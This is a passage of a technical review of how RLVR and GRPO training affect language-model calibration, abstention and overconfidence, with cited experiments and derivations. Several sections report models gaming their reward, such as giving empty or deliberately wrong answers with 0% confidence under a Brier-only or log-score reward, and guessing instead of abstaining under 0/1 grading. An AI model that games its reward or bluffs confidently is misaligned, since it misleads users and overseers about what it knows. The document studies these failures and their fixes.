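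Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a grader gives only 1 or 0, and always gives 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. This is because some response has a chance of earning 1, and an abstention has none. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. A model would therefore do best by answering every question, however well or badly it knew its own chances. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students who bluff on an exam that deducts nothing for errors.

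### From exam scores to training rewards

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) focus on benchmarks more than training rewards. Nine of the ten popular evaluations they checked grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They add that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by such scores, so the scores shape models even if no training run optimises them directly. On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it answers almost every question, but more than three quarters of its answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

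In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors. Four frontier models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this safeguard lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, but when a point was subtracted for each error, it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the safeguard for all four models.

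In RLVR the incentive is more direct, because the update rule maximises the 0/1 score itself. Damani and colleagues make this argument, and in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, Mehul Damani says that standard training gives the model "no incentive to express uncertainty".

Abstention disappears because its advantage is lower than the average advantage of answering. Suppose the model abstains on half of its rollouts for the sculptor question and is right on 30% of the others. The average reward is 0.15. Before any division by the standard deviation, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.85, while each wrong answer and each abstention has −0.15. Right and wrong answers together average +0.15, so training moves probability from abstaining to answering.

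The push against abstention gets weaker as the question gets harder. If only 3% of the answers were right, answering would average +0.015. If none were right, there would be no update. So the push is weakest on the questions where abstention is most useful. If abstention vanishes on those too, the habit of answering has probably spread from easier questions, since the same weights handle both.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that refusal rates often collapse after RLVR, citing experiments by Song and colleagues. The incentive to guess can explain such a collapse, but it can't explain the loss of abstention that Zeng and colleagues saw during SFT, because SFT uses no reward.

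### Charging for errors

The obvious repair is to make errors cost something. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs $\lambda$. A model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only if the expected reward is positive:

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The penalty therefore sets the confidence above which answering is worthwhile. For a threshold $t$, the grader deducts $\lambda = t/(1-t)$ points for an error, which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 preprint incorrectly gives 2 for the 75% threshold.) Awarding $t$ points for an abstention and 0 for an error has the same effect, because it only shifts and rescales the three scores. Some school and university entrance exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers to discourage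 guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when they do. The four frontier models did abstain more as the stated stakes rose, but not nearly enough. At stakes equivalent to an error penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than never answering. Telling a model the rule is evidently not enough, because the model must also judge its own chances well and act on that judgment. These models failed at one or both.

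Wu and colleagues made an early attempt to train a model to follow a stated threshold. They put a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt and trained with the matching penalty, but the model's error rate hardly changed with the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has four wrong answers and four abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the average reward is −0.5, so each abstention is 0.5 above it. With a penalty of 9, each abstention is 4.5 above the average. But the standard deviation also rises from 0.5 to 4.5, so after the division every abstention gets an advantage of +1 regardless of the penalty. The same cancellation happens in any group with only two different rewards. Groups that include correct answers, wrong answers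 and abstentions can keep some information about the penalty, but they were rare and became rarer during training.

He and colleagues removed the division and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 maths and reading questions. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they put the division back, the model's behaviour again didn't change with the threshold. The same thing happened when they removed the division but scaled the rewards so that the penalty never exceeded 1, so they started with the large penalties and reduced them gradually.

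This is good evidence that the penalty for an error controls abstention, as the guessing argument predicts. The control is imperfect, since the model's 81% accuracy is well short of the requested 90%. The shortfall was largest on obscure facts. On a verified subset of SimpleQA, it averaged 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for ordinary RLVR.

### Scoring the stated confidence

An error penalty teaches a model when to answer, but the user still doesn't learn whether an answer is 76% or 99% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues instead have the model state a confidence $q$ with every answer, and they subtract the Brier penalty from the correctness reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

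$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer at 100% confidence earns 1, as before, but a wrong answer at 100% now earns −1. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p$ minus the expected Brier penalty, which simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Reporting honest confidence, $q = p$, earns $p^2$. Claiming certainty earns $p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - 1$, the same as a guess earns when a wrong answer loses 1 point. For the sculptor question, where $p = 0.3$, honesty earns 0.09 and claiming certainty earns −0.4.

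The theorem in Damani and colleagues has two parts. For any given answer, reporting honest confidence gives the highest expected reward, because the Brier score is proper. Among answers reported with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward, because that reward is $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is right. If a model thinks that 24 is 60% likely to be right and 18 is 30% likely, its expected reward is 0.36 for answering 24 with 60% confidence and 0.09 for answering 18 with 30% confidence.

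The second part removes the incentive to achieve perfect calibration by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. This strategy earns 0 under the combined reward, so any honest attempt does better. Without the correctness term, the strategy is optimal. Damani and colleagues confirmed this by training an RLVR model further on the Brier penalty alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and both its accuracy and its calibration error fell to zero.

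On hard questions, an honest answer earns only slightly more than the trick does, with an expected reward of 0.0025 when it has a 5% chance of being right. Raising the success rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to the expected RLCR reward, but 0.05 to RLVR's plain 0/1 reward. RLCR therefore gives less reward than RLVR for early progress on hard questions, and more for progress on questions the model already gets right most of the time.

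### Why the log score fails in its place

The log score is also proper, so it might seem a natural substitute for the Brier score. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer minus the log penalty. An honest model then expects

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.6$ this is 0.6 − 0.31 − 0.37, or about −0.07. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, has no penalty and earns 0. So the model earns more by giving an answer it knows is wrong than by giving one that is probably right and reporting its confidence honestly. The same is true for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

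The problem arises because the log penalty for stating low confidence in a correct answer can exceed the reward for being correct. If a model states 1% confidence, its log penalty is 4.6 points higher when it is right than when it is wrong, which outweighs the one point it gains for correctness. Under the Brier score, the difference is 0.98 and can never exceed 1. Giving correctness a weight of $\lambda$ instead of 1 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because for any finite weight, the expected reward for an honest model still falls as $p$ rises from 0 to $1/(1+e^{\lambda})$.

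Damani and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from a five-way lottery with unknown odds and had to predict the next one. The prompt also allowed it to answer "−1" with zero confidence. With the log score, the model answered −1 nearly every time and had an accuracy of 0. With the Brier score, it made real predictions and had an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02.

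The collapse did not occur on real questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. There, the log version reached an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier version. This may be because the toy prompt offered the model a ready-made wrong answer, while on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover for itself the strategy of answering wrongly on purpose. The log score therefore risks causing the collapse but does not always cause it.

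### What happened to the trained models

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B separately on two datasets. The first was 20,000 examples from HotpotQA. They removed one of the two key paragraphs from a third of these examples and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without enough information. The second was 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. Each run made one pass through the data, with 32 rollouts per question. They then tested every model on the subject it was trained on and on five or six other datasets.

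| Training | Accuracy, same subject | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before HotpotQA) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| None (before maths) | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| RLVR on maths | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
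| RLCR on maths | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

RLCR clearly beats RLVR on calibration, with similar accuracy. The effect of RLVR on the base model is harder to interpret. On HotpotQA itself, RLVR improved ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose by 23 points. AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, so the model's stated confidence, which had barely helped to spot errors before training, no longer helped at all. The ECE of 0.37 after training equalled the error rate, which suggests that the model was nearly certain of every answer. The published histograms also show almost all of the RLVR model's confidence between 0.9 and 1.

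The base model was already close to full confidence. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. The estimated average is about 93% for the base model and 100% after RLVR, both on HotpotQA and on the other tasks. On the other tasks, accuracy barely changed, so the extra confidence raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

In one published example, all three models named the wrong person when asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018. The base model stated 95% confidence, the RLVR model 100% and the RLCR model 25%.

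Isha Puri, who led the work with Damani, told MIT EECS that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. The evidence for that claim is weaker than the evidence for RLCR, because the RLVR model and the base model were asked for their confidence in different ways. RLVR never trained the model to state a confidence, so Damani and colleagues added a sentence after its finished response for it to complete with a number. The base model's prompt asked for a confidence from the start. When the RLVR model instead got RLCR's prompt, which asks for an analysis of uncertainty first, its ECE on the other tasks was 0.39, about the same as the base model's 0.40. This comparison is also uneven, because the base model did not get the longer prompt. But changing the prompt moved the RLVR model's ECE by as much as the difference attributed to training.

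Two other starting models also showed no clear damage. RLVR on HotpotQA left OLMo-2-7B-Instruct's ECE on other tasks at 0.48. For Qwen3-8B, ECE went from 0.28 to 0.29, while AUROC rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.62. RLVR consistently left existing overconfidence in place.

Damani and colleagues report in an appendix that they removed standard-deviation normalization from GRPO because it might interfere with learning from extreme miscalibration. The normalization therefore can't be responsible for any of these results.

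The RLVR model's token probabilities and solutions also contained information about its errors that its stated confidence lacked. On HotpotQA, the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, although the probabilities were far too high. On maths, a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier that read the RLVR model's solutions reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.47 for the model's stated confidence and 0.67 for RLCR's.

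RLCR's confidence adapts only partly to new subjects. The model trained on HotpotQA correctly answered 12% of the questions in SimpleQA and 91% of those in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Its ECE implies an average confidence of roughly 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, so it was very overconfident on the harder set and very underconfident on the easier one. RLVR had a lower ECE on CommonsenseQA, 0.09 against RLCR's 0.30, only because the questions are easy.

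### The missing push towards certainty

The guessing argument correctly explains why outcome training doesn't reward abstention, but it is a much weaker explanation of why models sound certain. The 0/1 reward encourages a model to always answer, not to always claim 100% confidence. If a model guesses a sculptor's birth year with a 30% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.3 whether it adds "I'm certain" or "this is a guess".

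This can be made exact for a confidence that comes after the answer. Let $h$ be everything up to and including the answer, and let $s$ be the confidence statement that follows. The verifier's reward $r$ is already fixed by $h$, so the average update to the confidence statement is

$$(r-b)\sum_s \pi_\theta(s \mid h)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s \mid h) = (r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_s \pi_\theta(s \mid h) = 0$$

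The same cancellation makes it safe to subtract a baseline. In any one batch, some statements gain and others lose by chance, with no systematic direction. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that nothing in RLVR's objective pushes a confident error down. By the same reasoning, nothing in it directly pushes a cautious answer up to 100%.

So the certainty has to come from something else, and much of it may be there from the start. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per maths question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any further reinforcement learning. All three models put most of their stated confidence on a few high values, even when they were wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. An outcome reward doesn't need to create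 overconfidence in models like these, because they already have it and the reward doesn't penalise it. The same starting point can also limit how well calibration rewards work. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve.

High starting confidence doesn't explain the rise from 93% to 100% in Damani and colleagues' main experiment, if that rise is real. Training a model to commit to an answer might also make it state higher confidence when asked, because the same weights produce answers, hedges and confidence statements. A comparison in the paper's appendix offers some support. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error, then asked for its confidence using a prompt that told it never to abstain. Although the reward didn't score confidence statements, the model's ECE on other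 tasks was 0.35, compared with 0.46 for RLVR, and its AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.50. Rewarding abstention seems to have made the model's stated confidence somewhat more accurate, though the different prompt may account for part of the change.

The zero-gradient result also doesn't cover doubt expressed before the answer, because a phrase like "let me check that" can change the model's conclusion, and the reward for the result applies to every word of the reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proposes a broader cause, calling overconfidence a structural consequence of rewarding whole responses for correctness. Its argument relies on mode collapse, the concentration of probability on a few responses, so it depends on how training changes the whole distribution, not on how the reward treats guesses.

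## Explanation two: dividing by the group's spread biases learning

Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO made models overconfident even when the reward was a proper scoring rule, which gives honest probabilities the highest expected reward and so should produce a calibrated model. They used the log score to reward models for predicting the chance of an event, and the models ended up close to certain. The cause was GRPO's advantage estimate, which divides by the group's standard deviation. When they removed that division and kept the same reward, the models were well calibrated.

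In their task, unlike in ordinary question answering, the model's whole answer is a probability $\hat p$ that some event will happen. Every rollout in the group is then scored against the same outcome, whether or not the event happened.

### Two spreads instead of one

Suppose the event has a true probability $p$. Let $r(\hat p,1)$ be the reward for predicting $\hat p$ if the event happens and $r(\hat p,0)$ the reward if it doesn't, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the policy's average rewards in those two cases. The true advantage of predicting $\hat p$ is

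$$A(\hat p) = p\,[r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1] + (1-p)\,[r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0]$$

Subtracting the group's mean reward, and doing nothing else, recovers this on average, up to a constant factor of $(G-1)/G$ for a group of size $G$. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which depends on the outcome. Its average advantage is approximately

$$\hat A(\hat p) \approx \frac{p}{\sigma_1+\epsilon}\,[r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1] + \frac{1-p}{\sigma_0+\epsilon}\,[r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0]$$

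where $\sigma_1$ is the typical spread of the group's rewards when the event happens, $\sigma_0$ is the spread when it doesn't, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the two spreads were equal, the division would change only the size of the update. When they differ, it changes how much each outcome counts.

For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a policy predicts 0.70 half the time and 0.99 the other half. The table gives the natural-log scores and compares the score for 0.99 with the group's average.

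| Outcome | Chance | Score of 0.70 | Score of 0.99 | 0.99 minus average | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.36 | −0.01 | +0.17 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.3 | −1.20 | −4.61 | −1.70 | −1 |

The true advantage of predicting 0.99 is 0.7 × 0.17 − 0.3 × 1.70, or about −0.39, so training should make that prediction rarer. After the division, the advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so GRPO makes the prediction more common. The log score discourages overconfidence with a penalty that occurs less often than the gain but is about ten times as large. The division makes the two the same size, so only their frequencies matter.

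Using the Brier score doesn't remove the bias. The true advantage of 0.99 becomes −0.04, but the normalized advantage is still +0.4 because each normalized deviation is again +1 or −1.

The approximation assumes large groups, but very small groups behave in much the same way. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. If the two rollouts predict different probabilities, the higher one gets +1 with probability $p$ and −1 with probability $1-p$, for an average of $2p-1$. This average is positive when the event is more likely than not, no matter how far the higher prediction overshoots $p$.

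### Why the drift doesn't stop at the truth

The bias depends on what the policy currently predicts. Bereket and Leskovec simulated the advantages for an event with a 70% chance under three policies. When the policy spread its predictions evenly from 1% to 99%, the normalized advantages were close to the true ones, so training starts off in the right direction. When the predictions clustered around 70%, GRPO overestimated the advantage of higher predictions, and the overestimate was larger when the policy was already very overconfident.

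A short calculation shows why the process feeds itself. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove that in large groups the normalized update is locally equivalent to a correct update towards the wrong target. To get that target, divide each outcome's probability by its spread, then rescale the results so that they sum to 1. Now suppose the policy's predictions all lie close to some value $m$. A small change in the prediction changes the log score at a rate of $1/m$ if the event happens and $1/(1-m)$ if it doesn't, so $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are in the ratio $(1-m):m$. The target is then

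$$t = \frac{pm}{pm+(1-p)(1-m)}$$

For the event with a 70% chance, this gives:

| Policy currently predicts about | GRPO pushes it towards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 85% | 93% |
| 95% | 98% |

The target odds are the event's true odds multiplied by the odds the policy currently gives. If the event's true probability is above 50%, the target is therefore always higher than the current prediction, so the prediction keeps rising toward the maximum. This happens even when the true probability is 51%, only more slowly. If the true probability is below 50%, the prediction falls toward the minimum in the same way.

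Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern of bias when they simulated the Brier score, and they conjectured that other strictly proper scoring rules would produce it too. The conjecture holds for any smooth proper rule when the policy's predictions are tightly clustered. Because the rule is proper, the expected gain and loss from a small change must cancel at the honest prediction, which fixes the ratio of the two spreads at $(1-m):m$ for every such rule.

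### Twenty invented categories and 2,000 real genes

In their first experiment, Bereket and Leskovec created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, gave each category a random true rate between 0 and 1, and drew yes-or-no answers at those rates. In place of a language model, they used a simple table of adjustable numbers that produced one token, a probability from 0.01 to 0.99.

The second experiment used Qwen3-4B and real biological data from a published dataset. Researchers had used CRISPR to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes in human cells, one at a time, and recorded the effects. Given a gene's name and a list of 15 marker genes describing a feature of the cell, the model predicted the probability that reducing the gene's activity would strongly affect that feature. Each group had four rollouts. Bereket and Leskovec tested the model on genes absent from training.

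| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic | ECE, CRISPR | AUROC, synthetic | AUROC, CRISPR | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

In the synthetic experiment, GRPO predicted 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below. These predictions match the size of the error, since rates drawn evenly from 0.5 to 1 average 0.75, which is 0.24 below 0.99. The CRISPR model's predictions were nearly as extreme. Its ECE was close to the value of about 0.32 that a model with the same accuracy would have if it predicted only 1% or 99%.

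Accuracy here means how often the model's prediction falls on the correct side of 50%. Moving a prediction from 70% to 99% keeps it on the same side, so the overconfidence doesn't lower accuracy. It does lower AUROC, because predictions of 60% and 90% both end up at 99% and the model no longer ranks one above the other.

RLOO and GRPO without the division use the same advantage up to a constant factor, so their results should agree, and the RLOO result is not fully independent evidence that the division is the cause. The PPO result is stronger evidence because PPO estimates its baseline with a separate network.

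Clipping could also have caused the miscalibration, since it too biases the policy gradient. In the synthetic experiment, Bereket and Leskovec compared one update per batch of rollouts, where clipping has no effect, with ten updates under a normal clipping range and ten under an extremely tight one. GRPO's ECE was 0.239 in all three settings, and no other algorithm's ECE went above 0.008. The CRISPR runs all used clipping, and three of the four were well calibrated.

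The CRISPR comparison is somewhat unfair to GRPO because Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the training step with the best validation reward for the other three algorithms. GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall much earlier, and they wanted to see where it would end up. Stopping the GRPO run at its best point would probably have produced a less overconfident model.

### The same bias in forecasting real events

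Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) independently found the problem three months before Bereket and Leskovec's paper, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with the Brier score as the reward. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 7.9% were below 10% or above 90%. Turtel and colleagues argue, much as in the worked example, that normalizing each question's rewards erases the asymmetry between frequent small gains and rare large penalties.

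The share of extreme forecasts is only a rough sign of miscalibration, since some events are near-certain. But an exact 0 is hard to defend. In one case the model's reasoning described an event as extremely unlikely, "almost zero", and the model then forecast 0.000. A later run without the division, on about 110,000 questions and with extra penalties for malformed text, produced a model with an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.089 before training.

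Ye and colleagues provide the best replication, because it is recent, large and controlled. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search news articles and forecast events, many of which had more than two possible outcomes. They trained it with and without the division, using either the Brier score or the log score as the reward. With either reward, the division made both scores steadily worse during training, while the accuracy of the model's top choice hardly changed.

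They also split the Brier score into reliability, which measures calibration, and resolution, which measures discrimination. Most of the damage was to reliability, as Bereket and Leskovec's account predicts. The bias appeared even though the mathematics doesn't strictly cover these runs. It assumes that all the rollouts in a group are based on the same evidence, but here each rollout ran its own searches.

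With more than two outcomes, whether the division causes overconfidence depends on how the spreads vary between outcomes. Ye and colleagues prove that it sharpens the forecast if more likely outcomes have smaller spreads. If the spreads follow another pattern, it can flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. Suppose three outcomes have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their spreads are in the ratio 6:3:1. Dividing each chance by its spread then gives a target of one third for each, which is underconfident about the most likely outcome. In Ye and colleagues' runs, the forecasts became too sharp.

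Some later work on forecasting omits this division. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), for example, only subtracts the group mean, to preserve the scoring rule's incentives.

### What the division does to a 0/1 reward

All of these experiments trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events. Most RLVR runs instead use a 0/1 reward for correctness, and the same answer always gets the same reward. Within a group, correct rollouts score above the mean and incorrect ones score below it. Dividing by a positive number can't change that, so the sign-flip argument doesn't apply.

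Dividing by the group's spread also does not push a model to state higher confidence after its answer, because the average update to such a statement is still zero, as in the guessing argument.

What the division does change is how much each question counts. If a rollout has probability $p$ of being right, the standard deviation of its reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a large group, GRPO therefore multiplies the question's gradient by

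$$w(p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This weight is 2 for a question the model gets right half the time, 4.6 at 95% and about 10 at 99%. The weight is symmetric around 50%, so a question with a 1% success rate also gets about 10, and its rare correct rollouts have very large advantages. The lucky-guess explanation starts from these large advantages.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, restate an earlier result that dividing by the group's spread changes the training objective from the average success rate $p$ to the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose slope is $w(p)$. On that scale, going from 99% to 100% on one question adds 0.200, and going from 50% to 60% on another adds 0.201. Under the plain success rate, the second improvement would count ten times as much as the first.

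So GRPO keeps pushing the model to improve on questions it already gets right about 99% of the time. The last wrong answers disappear, all samples give the same answer, and entropy on those questions falls towards zero. The model loses variety, but it isn't overconfident on these questions because the remaining answers are right. The weighting could cause overconfidence only if this loss of variety spread to questions the model gets wrong. Bay and Yearick did not test for that, and their experiments didn't involve a language model.

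The effect is also weaker than the formula suggests, because real groups are small. At a 99% success rate, 92% of groups of eight contain no wrong answer and produce no update. Nearly all the rest contain exactly one, which gives a standard deviation of 0.33 and a weight of 3 instead of the formula's 10. Bay and Yearick show that with a 0/1 reward, the size of a GRPO update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. Without the division, it is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. A group with one wrong answer in eight produces an update 66% as large as an evenly split group's, compared with 44% without the division. GRPO still learns most from evenly split groups, but by a smaller margin than it would without the division.

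Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect using 215,608 maths problems for which Llama-3.1-8B's success rate was known. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% receive 24.7% of the total gradient with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%. This difference of under 3 points is too small to explain a general collapse of uncertainty.

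### Dr. GRPO's case against the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already objected to this reweighting in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, calling it a question-level difficulty bias. They note that advantages are commonly normalized in reinforcement learning, but usually with one standard deviation computed over a whole batch, which doesn't change the relative weight of questions. GRPO computes a separate standard deviation for each question, so questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong count for more than they should.

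"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" also identifies a second bias in GRPO. GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length, so a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens gets a quarter of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets. This favours long wrong answers over short ones. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which removes the divisions by length and by the group's spread and keeps only the subtraction of the group's mean.

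Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems with a 0/1 reward. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when the reward was barely improving. Under Dr. GRPO, response length levelled off, wrong answers were much shorter than under GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. They also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight graphics processors.

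This comparison is weak evidence about the standard deviation, because Liu and colleagues removed both divisions together and the main benefit, shorter wrong answers, is what one would expect from removing the division by length. They also did not measure calibration. Their argument for removing the standard deviation is mainly that the term doesn't belong in an unbiased policy gradient. Bereket and Leskovec later provided evidence that dividing by the standard deviation can do harm. They left out the division by length in all their CRISPR runs, so the overconfidence there must come from the standard deviation.

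### The case for keeping it

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of the division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. They treat it as a way to choose the step size separately for each question. When a model is right on almost all or almost none of its attempts at a question, the expected reward for that question curves only gently as the weights change, so a large step is safe. When the attempts are evenly split between right and wrong, it can curve sharply, and a large step might overshoot. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the steps in the first case larger relative to those in the second. Ge and colleagues prove that this speeds up convergence in a simplified model if the average standard deviation over the run is below 0.4 and different questions don't interfere with each other. In their experiments, gradients from different questions were nearly independent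 at first but became less so during training.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After 300 steps, the version with the division was ahead by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, though the gap later narrowed. For a 7-billion-parameter model on problems it could mostly solve already, the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. The division did help the larger model when the training problems were harder, but that comparison rests on a single run. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the division also raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of questions from 0.88 to 0.99.

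Ge and colleagues are probably right, and so are Bereket and Leskovec, because the two papers cover different rewards. Ge and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer and a fixed 0/1 reward. Each question then has a single standard deviation, and dividing by it changes the length of that question's step but not its direction. When the reward depends on an uncertain outcome, there are two standard deviations, and dividing by them also changes the direction, so a faster step helps only if that direction is still right. Ge and colleagues measured only accuracy, the one measure that didn't reveal the problem in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

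*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes a similar distinction between noisy and noise-free rewards. If several responses are about equally good and a noisy scorer gives them slightly different rewards, dividing by the group's spread makes the noise as large as a real difference in quality. Removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses scored by a learned reward model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. He and colleagues also found that removing it had no consistent effect on how well their models answered questions, although the division had stopped those models from responding to the size of the error penalty.

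Removing the division also has drawbacks. Turtel and colleagues' unnormalized model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or produced gibberish, so they added penalties to suppress this. They also note that removal was safer with the Brier score than it would be with an unbounded reward, because no single forecast can lose more than 1 point. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. With the division, 76% of the model's outputs had the right format, but without it, none did in any of the five runs, and accuracy was about one percentage point lower.

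Adding a calibration term to a correctness reward may cause the same problem, since the combined reward also has parts on different scales. But Damani and colleagues' calibration reward worked without dividing by the group's spread, so the problem doesn't always occur.

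## Explanation three: maximising reward concentrates probability

Even without the division by the group's spread, a model trained on a 0/1 reward can end up repeating the same few responses. According to the third explanation, this narrowing comes from maximising expected reward by gradient ascent, which raises the probability of common correct answers faster than that of rare ones. It can happen without a biased estimate or an incentive to guess. The argument is about the spread of a model's outputs (token entropy and agreement between samples) and has little to do with the confidence the model states.

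### One right answer earns as much as many

Suppose the prompt is "Name a prime number between 20 and 30". There are two right answers, 23 and 29. Before training, the model answers 23 on 50% of attempts, 29 on 30% and 27, which is wrong, on 20%. Its expected reward is the total probability of a right answer, 0.8. A model that answered 23 on 80% of attempts and never answered 29 would have the same expected reward, and so would one that gave each right answer on 40% of attempts.

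*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves the general result that every policy that puts all its probability on correct responses earns the maximum reward, whether it spreads it over one such response or a thousand. According to the paper, the objective does not favour any particular way of dividing probability among correct responses.

Most maths questions have only one right final answer, so the alternatives are different correct solutions that lead to it. Lochab and colleagues treat all solutions that use the same strategy as a single outcome. In programming, the alternatives are different programs that pass the same tests.

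Indifference doesn't cause narrowing. It only means that the reward does nothing to prevent it, so the direction has to come from somewhere else.

### Why common answers gain most

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out the direction for a very simple policy. It has one adjustable score $z_i$ for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Gradient ascent on the expected reward then changes each score at the rate

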